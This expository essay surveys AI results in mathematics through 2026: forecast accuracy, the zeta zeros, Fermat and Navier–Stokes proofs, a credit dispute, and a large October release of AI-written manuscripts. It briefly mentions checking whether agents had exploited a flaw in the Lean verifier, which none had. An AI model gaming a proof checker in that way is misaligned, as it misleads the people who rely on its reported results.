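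Gasarch had also misjudged how AI would work. Another of the problems is to find how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that four are not enough, using a network of 1,581 points. When Gasarch heard that OpenAI had ruled out five colours as well, he assumed that the AI had searched cleverly for a larger network. The proof instead shows that any colouring with five colours would imply one with a certain mathematical regularity, and that no such regular colouring exists. Gasarch's recollections of his surprise are weaker evidence than a dated forecast, but he had little reason to exaggerate how wrong he had been.

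In September 2026, a week after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Aaronson recalled what he and his colleagues used to say around 2006, when most of them regarded an AI takeover as science fiction. They argued that there would be plenty of warning, because AI agents would first break out of containment and hack websites, and AI would solve major mathematical problems, even the Millennium problems. "*That* will be the time to panic!" they said. According to Aaronson, even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have agreed. He presents his own alarm as simply this sceptical 2006 position applied to the news of 2026, and objects to people who choose a new test each time AI passes the old one.

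This was not a forecast of a date, and it rests on one person's memory of conversations from 20 years ago. Still, it makes it harder to argue now that solving such problems was always going to be a minor step. However, the sceptics of 2006 may have chosen the wrong warning sign. They presumably chose the Millennium problems because they assumed that only a machine with broad, humanlike ability could solve one, and Litt's account of how the models do mathematics casts doubt on that assumption.

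### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

Todd's review, published on 24 October 2026, covers much more than mathematics. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and critics had accused him of believing AI companies' hype. When he compared the forecasts of the previous 18 months with events, he found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, and AI experts did so to a lesser degree. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

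| What was forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems with known answers | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people need for them | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
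| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts on the two tests were higher than most experts' but still far too low. He gives two reasons. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the scores by treating a rise from 2% to 4% like one from 10% to 12%, when on a curve that grows by a constant factor it is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

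Todd's scoring has limits because he selected the forecasts himself, several were his own, and they are not independent. If AI as a whole improves faster than people expect, test scores, task lengths and revenue will all exceed the forecasts, so the five underestimates may reflect a single mistake. Forecasters also did not underestimate everything. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by 2026. His forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

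At least one well-known forecast expected faster progress than occurred. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described a very rapid path to superhuman AI, with numbers for each stage. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace it described. They raised that figure to about 75% in July. Todd cites a later estimate of 70 to 90% and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. Its revenue forecast was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

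Forecasters were furthest off in mathematics. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted what happened. Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, and Todd recalls that the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd's own estimate was low partly because he believed there was a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a truly new insight, so high scores on FrontierMath would not soon lead to solutions of open problems.

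Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, partly because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. He gives up this view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) because the models can now solve important open problems in mathematics. By late August 2026, AI agents also held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus forecasting tournament.

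## AI results in mathematics, from early 2025 to September 2026

In early 2025, people mostly tested AI systems' mathematical ability on problems with known answers. AI systems then found better constructions for known problems, and later proofs for small open ones. By September 2026, AI agents had settled a Millennium Prize problem.

### From contest problems to open ones

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school pupils six problems over two days, with four and a half hours a day and seven points per problem. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of the 42 points, enough for a silver medal, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind read the problems in English, kept to the contest's time limit and wrote ordinary proofs. Each solved five problems and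 scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Official Olympiad graders marked Google DeepMind's solutions, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. The problems were new, but Olympiad problems are chosen knowing that they have fairly short solutions using school-level methods, an assurance researchers don't have about open problems.

FrontierMath, a test that the research organisation Epoch AI introduced in November 2024, consists of several hundred unpublished problems that go far beyond school methods. Many would take a specialist hours or days, and each has a definite answer that a program can check. At the launch, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. A month later OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for its model o3, but Epoch AI measured only about 10% for the version released in April 2025. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September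 2026. OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions, which is a reason for some caution about its own models' scores. A model can also get the right answer without a valid proof.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, found new mathematical constructions. A language model writes programs that construct an object, another program scores the results, and the language model modifies the best programs, over many rounds. One task was to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with as few multiplications of numbers as possible. The usual method takes 64. In 1969 Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice gives 7 · 7 = 49 for 4 × 4 matrices. AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 for matrices of complex numbers. On a set of more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known construction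 in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It works only where a computer can score each attempt, and its output is always an example. A proof of VP ≠ VNP has to show that no small circuit exists for the permanent, which AlphaEvolve could not have done, though it might have found a smaller circuit than those already known.

AI systems then began to solve open problems, mostly from a list of more than a thousand by Paul Erdős that Thomas Bloom keeps on a website. In the first big announcement, in October 2025, an OpenAI executive wrongly claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. It had found published solutions that Bloom had not known about. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved problem 728, about when one product of factorials divides another, with little human help. The proof came with a Lean version. Terence Tao accepted this as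 a real AI solution, but warned that such systems were solving the easiest problems and that people rarely reported the failures. The list also contains the Erdős–Turán conjecture about evenly spaced sequences, which AI proved later, so an Erdős problem can be of almost any difficulty.

In the summer of 2026, Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous question from 1939 about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. That summer, OpenAI's Astra also made the progress on ten long-standing problems that led Litt to concede his bet. In August, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers objected that the AI breakthroughs everyone quoted were counterexamples and not proofs, according to TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. One counterexample refutes a general claim, so finding it can be more like AlphaEvolve's searches than like proving something about infinitely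 many cases. But Anthropic published a result the same month that did prove something about infinitely many cases.

### Two thirds of the zeta zeros

The complex numbers at which the Riemann zeta function equals zero determine how the prime numbers are distributed. According to the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, all the zeros that matter for this lie on one vertical line, where the real part is ½. Unable to prove this for every zero, mathematicians tried to prove it for as large a share as possible. Atle Selberg proved it for a share greater than zero in 1942, Norman Levinson raised the proved share to a third in 1974, and by 2020 others had refined Levinson's method to reach 5/12, or about 41.7%. Claude (2026), in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, raised it to 67.2% by a different method.

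This result was a by-product. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. In the first session, it tried 650 ideas and none worked. When Sumner told it to resume and believe in itself, Claude replied that more confidence could not turn a failed argument into a proof, but agreed to continue if it could honestly report whatever survived. It then directed about 60 subagents, separate copies of the model with one task each. They had to test their ideas on functions that resemble the zeta function but for which the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis is false. Any argument that also "proved" the hypothesis for those functions had to contain a mistake.

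The key step came from a subagent labeled E2. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* contains its transcript, which covers about three and a half hours on the night of 3 August. Claude, not a person, had told E2 to look for an upper bound on the number of zeros off the line. That approach failed, but E2 noticed that a related count gave information about the zeros on the line.

The argument builds a matrix from the zeros in a large range and studies its eigenvalues, numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space in different directions. Of the N zeros in the range, s lie on the line, and the others form p pairs of mirror images on either side of it. Each zero on the line can account for at most one positive eigenvalue, and so can each pair off the line, so the matrix has at most s + p positive eigenvalues. Known formulas connecting the zeros with the primes show that, apart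 from small errors, the eigenvalues add up to N and their squares to 4N/3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, at least N² ÷ (4N/3) = ¾N of the eigenvalues are then positive, so s + p is at least ¾N. But each pair contains two zeros, so s + 2p is at most N. Doubling the first inequality and subtracting the second gives s ≥ ½N, so at least half the zeros are on the line.

Claude first judged that a jump from 41.6% to 50% was probably a mistake. It gave the argument to three new subagents, which each looked for one specific error without seeing the others' work and found none. Sumner then asked whether the share could go higher. Another subagent replaced Cauchy–Schwarz with an inequality that treats the zeros on and off the line separately, which gave 4N − 2N − 4N/3 = ⅔N. A better choice of the functions used to build the matrix raised the share to 67.2%.

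Most of the ingredients were already in print. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery had used the same sum of squares to show that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple, meaning that each counts only once, but he had to assume the Riemann hypothesis. Later work by Aryan and by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh showed that his calculation with primes does not need the hypothesis, and Goldston and Suriajaya asked in print what would follow if the rest of the proof did not need it either. Enrico Bombieri had connected negative eigenvalues of similar matrices with zeros off the line. The new steps were to count the positive eigenvalues, combine that count with Montgomery's sum and find the sharper inequality. The argument is short, but specialists had missed it for years although they had all the parts. AI may have a particular advantage in finding such arguments because it can quickly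 try many unlikely combinations of known results.

According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Sumner mostly contributed encouragement. Only two of the 60 subagents developed the main ideas. Another 13 contributed to them, 30 tried to find new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. The work used 31 million output tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), and Anthropic says the main session lasted 54 hours. Two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then studied the proof and compared it with earlier work, and Claude produced a Lean version with another employee. People set the goal, insisted that the work continue, and did the final review, but they apparently contributed none of the central mathematics.

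When Anthropic published the result in August, it did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The method can miss a small proportion of zeros off the critical line. Claude's paper also shows that no argument using the same information could guarantee that more than about 68.2% of the zeros are simple, so the new result was already close to the method's limit.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean

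In 11 days, from 7 to 17 August 2026, Claude wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and Anthropic published it in early September. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, so the work tested Claude's ability to check mathematics rather than discover it.

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also has a group at Columbia University, chose the theorem to see whether Claude could make any progress on it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a community project with the same aim since 2024, funded by a five-year grant of £1 million. Claude followed an older version of the proof than Buzzard's project did. In this version, a solution of Fermat's equation would produce an unusual curve, the Frey curve. Wiles's argument connects this curve with a modular form, which is a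 highly symmetric function. A theorem by Kenneth Ribet shows that this modular form would have to be of a type that does not exist.

Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. The agents succeeded after Peng's team moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that his Columbia group had built with collaborators. It keeps a map of all the theorems and their dependencies, so that an agent can see what still needs a proof. It also stores statements and proofs in separate files, which makes Lean faster, and describes each theorem in ordinary language so that others can find and reuse it. TNW concluded that only the platform had changed between failure and success, but Anthropic also used a new program for coordinating the agents, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Either way, people solved the organisational problem that had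 stopped the first attempts.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics during the run except the one-line statement of the theorem. They occasionally set priorities, as when Peng asked the agents to finish a theorem by Barry Mazur soon. The agents built on a lot of earlier human work, including Mathlib, a detailed published exposition of the proof, and 106 files adapted from Buzzard's project and another one. They usually checked whether a statement was true before trying to prove it, which exposed several false ones early. They sometimes overestimated how long work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's theorem would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening.

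The formalisation contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many lines as Mathlib. It took about six billion output tokens, nearly 200 times as many as the zeta result. Buzzard ran the standard checks himself and looked for signs that the agents had exploited a flaw in Lean. He found about 100 lines that were neither definitions nor proofs, all harmless. He thinks the formalisation "adds nothing" to the mathematics, because he was already 99.9% certain that the theorem was true. But he was impressed that AI could formalise thousands of pages of literature in 11 days, and he expects people to start formalising new research as it appears.

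Formalisation can help with discovery too. Anthropic reports that Claude often writes parts of a proof in Lean while it is still working on a new result, to check that it is on the right track. But reading and organising the code is still slow. Mathlib's maintainers do not accept reviews by AI, and the library could not take in Claude's 13 million lines in their current form.

### The Navier–Stokes solution

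The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water or air moves. If u is its velocity and p its pressure, then

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f.

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right side adds up the effects of pressure differences, friction inside the fluid and an outside force f, such as gravity. The Millennium question is whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", reaching infinite speeds within a finite time. The official problem allows four answers. A solution can prove that every flow stays smooth without an outside force, either in unlimited space (statement A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). It can also prove that some flow breaks down, with a smooth outside force allowed, in unlimited space (C) or in periodic space (D). OpenAI's solution proves C and D.

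When a force is allowed, mathematicians can write down a flow that blows up and use the equation to calculate which force would cause it. Usually that force also becomes infinite or irregular, so the solution does not count. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin thread as it speeds up. The other terms in the equation grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth, and the total energy stays finite.

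Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed this approach while most others in the field relied on computer simulations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they combined infinitely many layers of flow, none of which blows up alone, into one that does. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but only with an irregular force. AI appears to have supplied the remaining step, which was to make the force smooth.

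On 1 September, OpenAI's staff heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they decided to try a new internal model on all the open ones and a few other problems. They gave different versions of each problem to separate groups of agents, so some groups tried to prove that fluids stay smooth and others that they can blow up. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem in about 50 hours, showing that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force. The staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others, and they switched to a better version of the model during the work. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof after 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another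 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

People guided the agents much as the head of a research team might, deciding which results looked promising, where to put the computing power and when to share ideas between groups. But according to Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, nobody on the team had research-level knowledge of fluid dynamics, so the team is very unlikely to have supplied the mathematical ideas.

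The effort was also far larger than for the other two results.

| Result | Output tokens | Price at $50 per million tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeta zeros | 31 million | about $1,600 | 54 hours for the main session |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | 6 billion | $300,000 | 11 days |
| Navier–Stokes | 130 billion | $6.5 million | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean |

The table uses the public price of Claude Fable 5.1, which TNW applied to the Fermat run. Willison based his estimate for OpenAI on the price of GPT-6 Astra, which works out to the same rate. All three results came from unreleased models, so the prices show relative scale, not what the companies paid. Willison's total of $15 million covers the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on every problem it attempted, including those it did not solve. Bubeck put the actual computing cost at several million dollars. The zeta result shows that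 a discovery can cost thousands of times less, although Claude did not solve the problem it was given.

### The dispute over credit

About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Levent Alpöge had shown that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. They had worked on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach for about a year, using models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Buckmaster describes the work as a personal collaboration, not an Anthropic project. Progress was slow until 15 August, when they obtained the Euler result. They also had a proof, not yet verified, for an easier version of Navier–Stokes.

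Buckmaster suspected that their work had helped OpenAI. He said that almost nobody else was using smooth forces and that OpenAI had started only after rumours about the pair began to spread. He had also put his drafts into Codex throughout the project. He asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them but got no answer, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. He stressed that he did not know whether the company had used his data and was not accusing anyone.

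OpenAI replied that neither its staff nor its agents had seen the pair's work before the pair released it, and that nobody had accessed their data to solve the problem. It added that the proofs differed significantly and that its own Euler result needed no outside force. At first the company said that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. According to Smithsonian Magazine, it later said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the system. That period includes the breakthrough of 15 August but not the earlier months of the project.

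They also disagree about private calls on 6 September. Buckmaster says that Bubeck twice asked to remove Alpöge as an author, and that when Buckmaster threatened to go public, Bubeck asked why he would ruin his own career. In TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck denies ever trying to take away credit for Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing whether Buckmaster could lead a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and that he thought a competitor's employee should not be an author of that paper. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career. Bubeck had also told Alpöge that the proof needed "very little human input", which Buckmaster disputes. OpenAI's own description of how its staff directed the agents supports Buckmaster, at least about the human role in organising the work.

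The use of a smooth force is weak evidence that OpenAI's model had learned from the drafts. Statements C and D of the official problem allow such a force, OpenAI had assigned both to groups of agents, and the agents could look up Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers in a stored copy of the internet. The similarity of the methods is a better argument for Buckmaster's suspicion. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck said that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem by completely different means from the pair's, but that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs. This could be because both relied on the same published work. Records of what the agents read and wrote, and of the model's training data, could help settle the matter.

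Even if the drafts helped, Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved the full Navier–Stokes problem, so the model could not have copied the whole proof from them. AI had also done much of the work on their side. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him the "most horrendous" he had ever read, and the two spent the following weeks trying to understand it and make it readable. The dispute therefore bears more on how much expert guidance AI needs to write such proofs than on whether it can write them. By OpenAI's account, non-specialists obtained the result in four days, starting from published ideas. If the drafts contributed, part of the result depended on a year of work by two mathematicians who knew which approach to pursue.

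The dispute has also made mathematicians more wary of discussing unfinished work. Tao warned that a mere rumour can now set off a massive AI effort to solve a problem before the people working on it have finished, and that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas. Fortnow observed in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that people can now also use a Lean proof as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before they have written an explanation that others can follow.

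## The releases of October and November 2026 before the VP ≠ VNP proofs

On 6 October 2026, four weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. It sorted them into 372 groups, each about one open problem and closely related questions. Earlier AI results had appeared a few at a time, and outsiders rarely learned how many attempts had failed. This time OpenAI also disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

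### 372 solutions from 4,000 problems

OpenAI did not explain in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, how it chose the 4,000 problems. At least one of the best-known results came from a prompt about a different problem. Xie (2026) reports in *What the Machine Invented*, a survey of 38 of the groups, that the model proved the Unique Games Conjecture as a step towards answering a different question about approximation.

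OpenAI said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a service anyone can buy. The Navier–Stokes proof had needed about 10,000 agents, plus staff to move them from problem to problem, so the October results are better evidence of what the model can do without so many agents or staff to direct them.

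Lance Fortnow pointed out in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the model had solved under 10% of the problems. It solved 372 of 4,000, or 9.3%. About half of the results were unverified at release, according to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), and counting only the verified ones would lower the rate to about 5%. Of Xie's 38 groups, which are among the most prominent, 19 had a Lean version of all or part of the main theorem.

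The results without Lean versions were less reliable. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and the company soon revised another 14. A checking program that Liu describes found mistakes in 11 of OpenAI's preprints. By contrast, no AI result with a Lean proof had needed retraction by 20 November, as Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

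A forecaster learns more from a solve rate than from a list of successes, because the list could come from a model that solves nearly everything or from one that rarely succeeds but has made many attempts. Suppose a model has a 9.3% chance of solving each of 20 famous problems. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it solves at least one is 1 − 0.907²⁰, or about 86%. If the lab then announced only its successes, readers would greatly overestimate the model's chance on the next problem. Failed attempts also add to the computing time needed per solution. If failures took as long as successes, OpenAI needed about 11 attempts, or 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro, for each solution.

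But a solve rate depends heavily on which problems people choose. Liu gives figures for two earlier tests from February 2026. In one, Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia worked on 700 of the Erdős problems. In the other, called First Proof, 11 mathematicians released ten lemmas, or intermediate steps, from their current research.

| System and problems | Attempted | Solved | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
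| Aletheia, Erdős problems | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| OpenAI's internal model, First Proof | 10 | about 5 | about 50% |
| Aletheia, First Proof | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| OpenAI's internal model, October release | about 4,000 | 372 | 9.3% |

The same system, Aletheia, solved 60% of one set and less than 1% of the other in the same month. OpenAI could have raised its rate by adding easy problems or lowered it by adding hopeless ones, so the 9.3% applies only to problems like those it chose. The company could probably have solved more of them with more than one attempt per problem. The figure was also soon out of date, because by 20 November AI had proved two major conjectures that the October release had left open, the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis.

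### The Unique Games Conjecture

In a unique game, one assigns each variable a value from a fixed list, such as the numbers 0 to 6. Each rule connects two variables, and for every value of the first, exactly one value of the second satisfies it. For example, a rule might require y to be x + 3, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 6. If some assignment satisfies all the rules, one can easily find it by picking a value for one variable, working out the others from the rules, and trying the next value if this leads to a contradiction. This method fails if even 1% of the rules have to be broken, because one does not know which ones to ignore.

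Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that for all small positive numbers ε and δ, there is a list of values for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some assignment satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the rules from games in which no assignment satisfies more than a share δ.

The conjecture matters because it determines how well computers can approximate many other problems. One is Max-Cut, the task of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard, but an algorithm by Michel Goemans and David Williamson always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. If Khot's conjecture is true, guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard. The release also contains a proof of this hardness result that does not use the conjecture.

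OpenAI's proof converts 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, into unique games. Such conversions replace each value with a long table of entries and add rules that compare pairs of entries. A table that correctly encodes a value must pass almost all the comparisons, and any table that passes many of them must reveal a value. These requirements conflict, because comparisons strict enough to expose incorrect tables tend to reject correct ones too. The model constructed a new kind of table and a new way of choosing the pairs. Together they satisfy the first requirement and allow an existing theorem by Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra to establish the second. In 2018 Boaz Barak, Pravesh Kothari and David Steurer had proposed a more complicated test for the same purpose, but they could not fit it into the rest of the argument. Xie found no earlier construction like the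 new one. The Lean version has 475 files and also proves the earlier theorems the argument depends on.

### L = BPL

L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. This is enough to track a few positions in the input but not to copy it. BPL is the corresponding class for computers that can also toss coins and may answer wrongly with small probability.

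Random coin flips can help a computer that has little memory. For example, it can check whether two points in a network are connected by wandering at random from the first and seeing whether it reaches the second, while remembering little more than where it is. In 2005 Omer Reingold showed that a computer can solve this problem in equally little memory without coin flips. OpenAI's model proved the same for every problem in BPL. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that nobody seriously doubted this, but that a whole community of researchers had been trying to prove it.

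Much of their work concerned pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string into a long one that the computer cannot distinguish from real coin tosses. Instead of using one, the model represented the computation as a network of memory states, according to Xie, and rewrote the network so that each step has only a small weight. It then estimated the outcome from samples that all depend on one random string of logarithmic length. There are only polynomially many such strings, so a computer can try them all and no longer needs coin tosses.

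### Matrix multiplication with exponent 9/4

The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, describes how the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows with n. The usual method takes about n³ operations, and Strassen's 1969 method takes about n^2.81. The exponent cannot be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. Between 1987 and early 2026, researchers lowered the best known value from about 2.376 to 2.371177. OpenAI's model lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, an improvement about 28 times as large.

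The argument is only 13 pages long. It uses Strassen's theory of a family of measures of how hard a calculation is. A measure in this family gives n × n matrix multiplication the value n^(3t), where t depends on the measure, and ω is the largest value of 3t. The model limited t using polynomial multiplication. Multiplying two polynomials with a coefficients each requires only 2a − 1 multiplications, so a quantity P(a), calculated from the measure, is at most (2a − 1)^(1/t). The model also proved a new inequality, which implies that P(a) is at least a^(4/3). For large a, both bounds can hold only if 1/t is at least 4/3. So t is at most 3/4, and ω is at most 9/4.

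The proof of the 9/4 result shows that faster methods exist without producing one, so it has no immediate practical use, even though fast matrix multiplication would be valuable in many kinds of computing. Xie found that several other proofs in the release also show that something exists without giving an example. One of them disproves a famous conjecture about colouring networks but doesn't give an explicit network that violates it.

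Fortnow wrote the next day that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. The three theorems above also answer Gowers's complaint from August that AI's breakthroughs were all counterexamples, since they are general statements about infinitely many cases. Litt's remark that the models covered only a sliver of mathematics is harder to assess. The release ranges from number theory to mathematical physics, but most of it answers questions people had already posed. Xie found many new lemmas and constructions in the 38 groups but no new foundational theory, and warns that these judgements are provisional because they rely largely on readings by AI.

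### A cubic bound for the permanent

The release also included progress on Valiant's problem. Fortnow had Claude compile a catalogue of the computer science results, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists "A cubic permanent–determinant lower bound" as number 108. The bound is on the number of rows a matrix needs for its determinant to equal the n × n permanent. The best general lower bound had been n²/2, which Mignon and Ressayre proved in 2004.

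When n doubles, the minimum guaranteed by a cubic bound becomes eight times as large, compared with four times under the old bound. For n = 100, n³ is a million and n²/2 is 5,000, although the actual minimum also depends on the constant in front of n³. The model must have used a different kind of argument from Mignon and Ressayre's, because theirs can never give more than n²/2.

The bound was still very far from proving VP ≠ VNP, since even a superpolynomial bound on the number of rows might not have been enough. Nobody could have inferred from this result that a full proof was seven weeks away. The result does show that OpenAI's model was already working on the permanent, and quite possibly the company had also given it Valiant's conjecture and the model had failed.

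The model had also improved other lower bounds for circuits. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the August release that led Litt to concede his bet, already included a result on arithmetic circuits. The company estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the public price of its Sol model. The October release added a bound for five-layer arithmetic circuits that multiply many matrices together, a task Limaye and colleagues had studied in 2021. It also contained a bound for three-layer logic circuits, for which the best earlier lower bounds on size were 2^(c√n) for some constant c. Xie used a lemma from that last proof to derive a new bound for logic circuits of every fixed depth from three upwards, so at least one of the model's ideas was useful beyond its original theorem.

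### The exponential-time hypothesis

Less than three weeks later, AI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had introduced it in 1999 as an assumption about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause contains up to three variables or their negations, and is satisfied if at least one of them is true. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than 0, so better algorithms could reduce the constant in the exponent but never make the exponent grow more slowly than n.

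OpenAI's model found an algorithm that does exactly that. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its running time, apart from a polynomial factor, is

2^(C·n·log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. Because log log n grows more slowly than √(log n), the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c. The algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length, and it can count the satisfying settings as well as decide whether there are any. OpenAI also published a Lean proof, with a slightly weaker bound.

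The gain is extremely slow to appear. With base-2 logarithms and C = 1, the exponent for a million variables is still about 967,000, so nobody will solve large formulas with this method. But the result damages the theory that researchers had built on the hypothesis. For example, they had used it to show that, for finding k points in a network that are all linked to each other, it is practically impossible to improve on trying every group of k points. Such conclusions may still be true, but they have lost their main support. Fortnow's co-author Gasarch had just published a book about such hardness results with Erik Demaine and Mohammad Hajiaghayi. Fortnow calls the book "badly timed".

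Even after the refutation, the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour through n cities, still takes about 2ⁿ steps. Translating it into 3-SAT creates so many new variables that the faster algorithm no longer helps. Speeding up all NP problems this way would require a far better algorithm for 3-SAT, and Fortnow says the new one does not come close.

Anthropic released its own paper on the refutation shortly after OpenAI. *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026) reports that the two companies' models reached the result independently. If so, both models were able to settle a question of this importance.

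The episode also showed the risk of relying on what experts believe. Researchers had been right to expect the Unique Games Conjecture and L = BPL to be true, but many had relied on the exponential-time hypothesis. The October release contained another surprise. In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently perform any operation on n quantum bits if it could consult a suitable table of yes-or-no answers. The model proved that it can, although Aaronson says most specialists expected the opposite. Theorists also widely believed VP ≠ VNP but could not prove it, and after October it was a little less safe to assume that such beliefs were correct.

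### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

In early November, the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. David Turturean and Jim Halverson led the work, which used an internal version of Claude directed by the company's own software. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says he does not know how much the software contributed.

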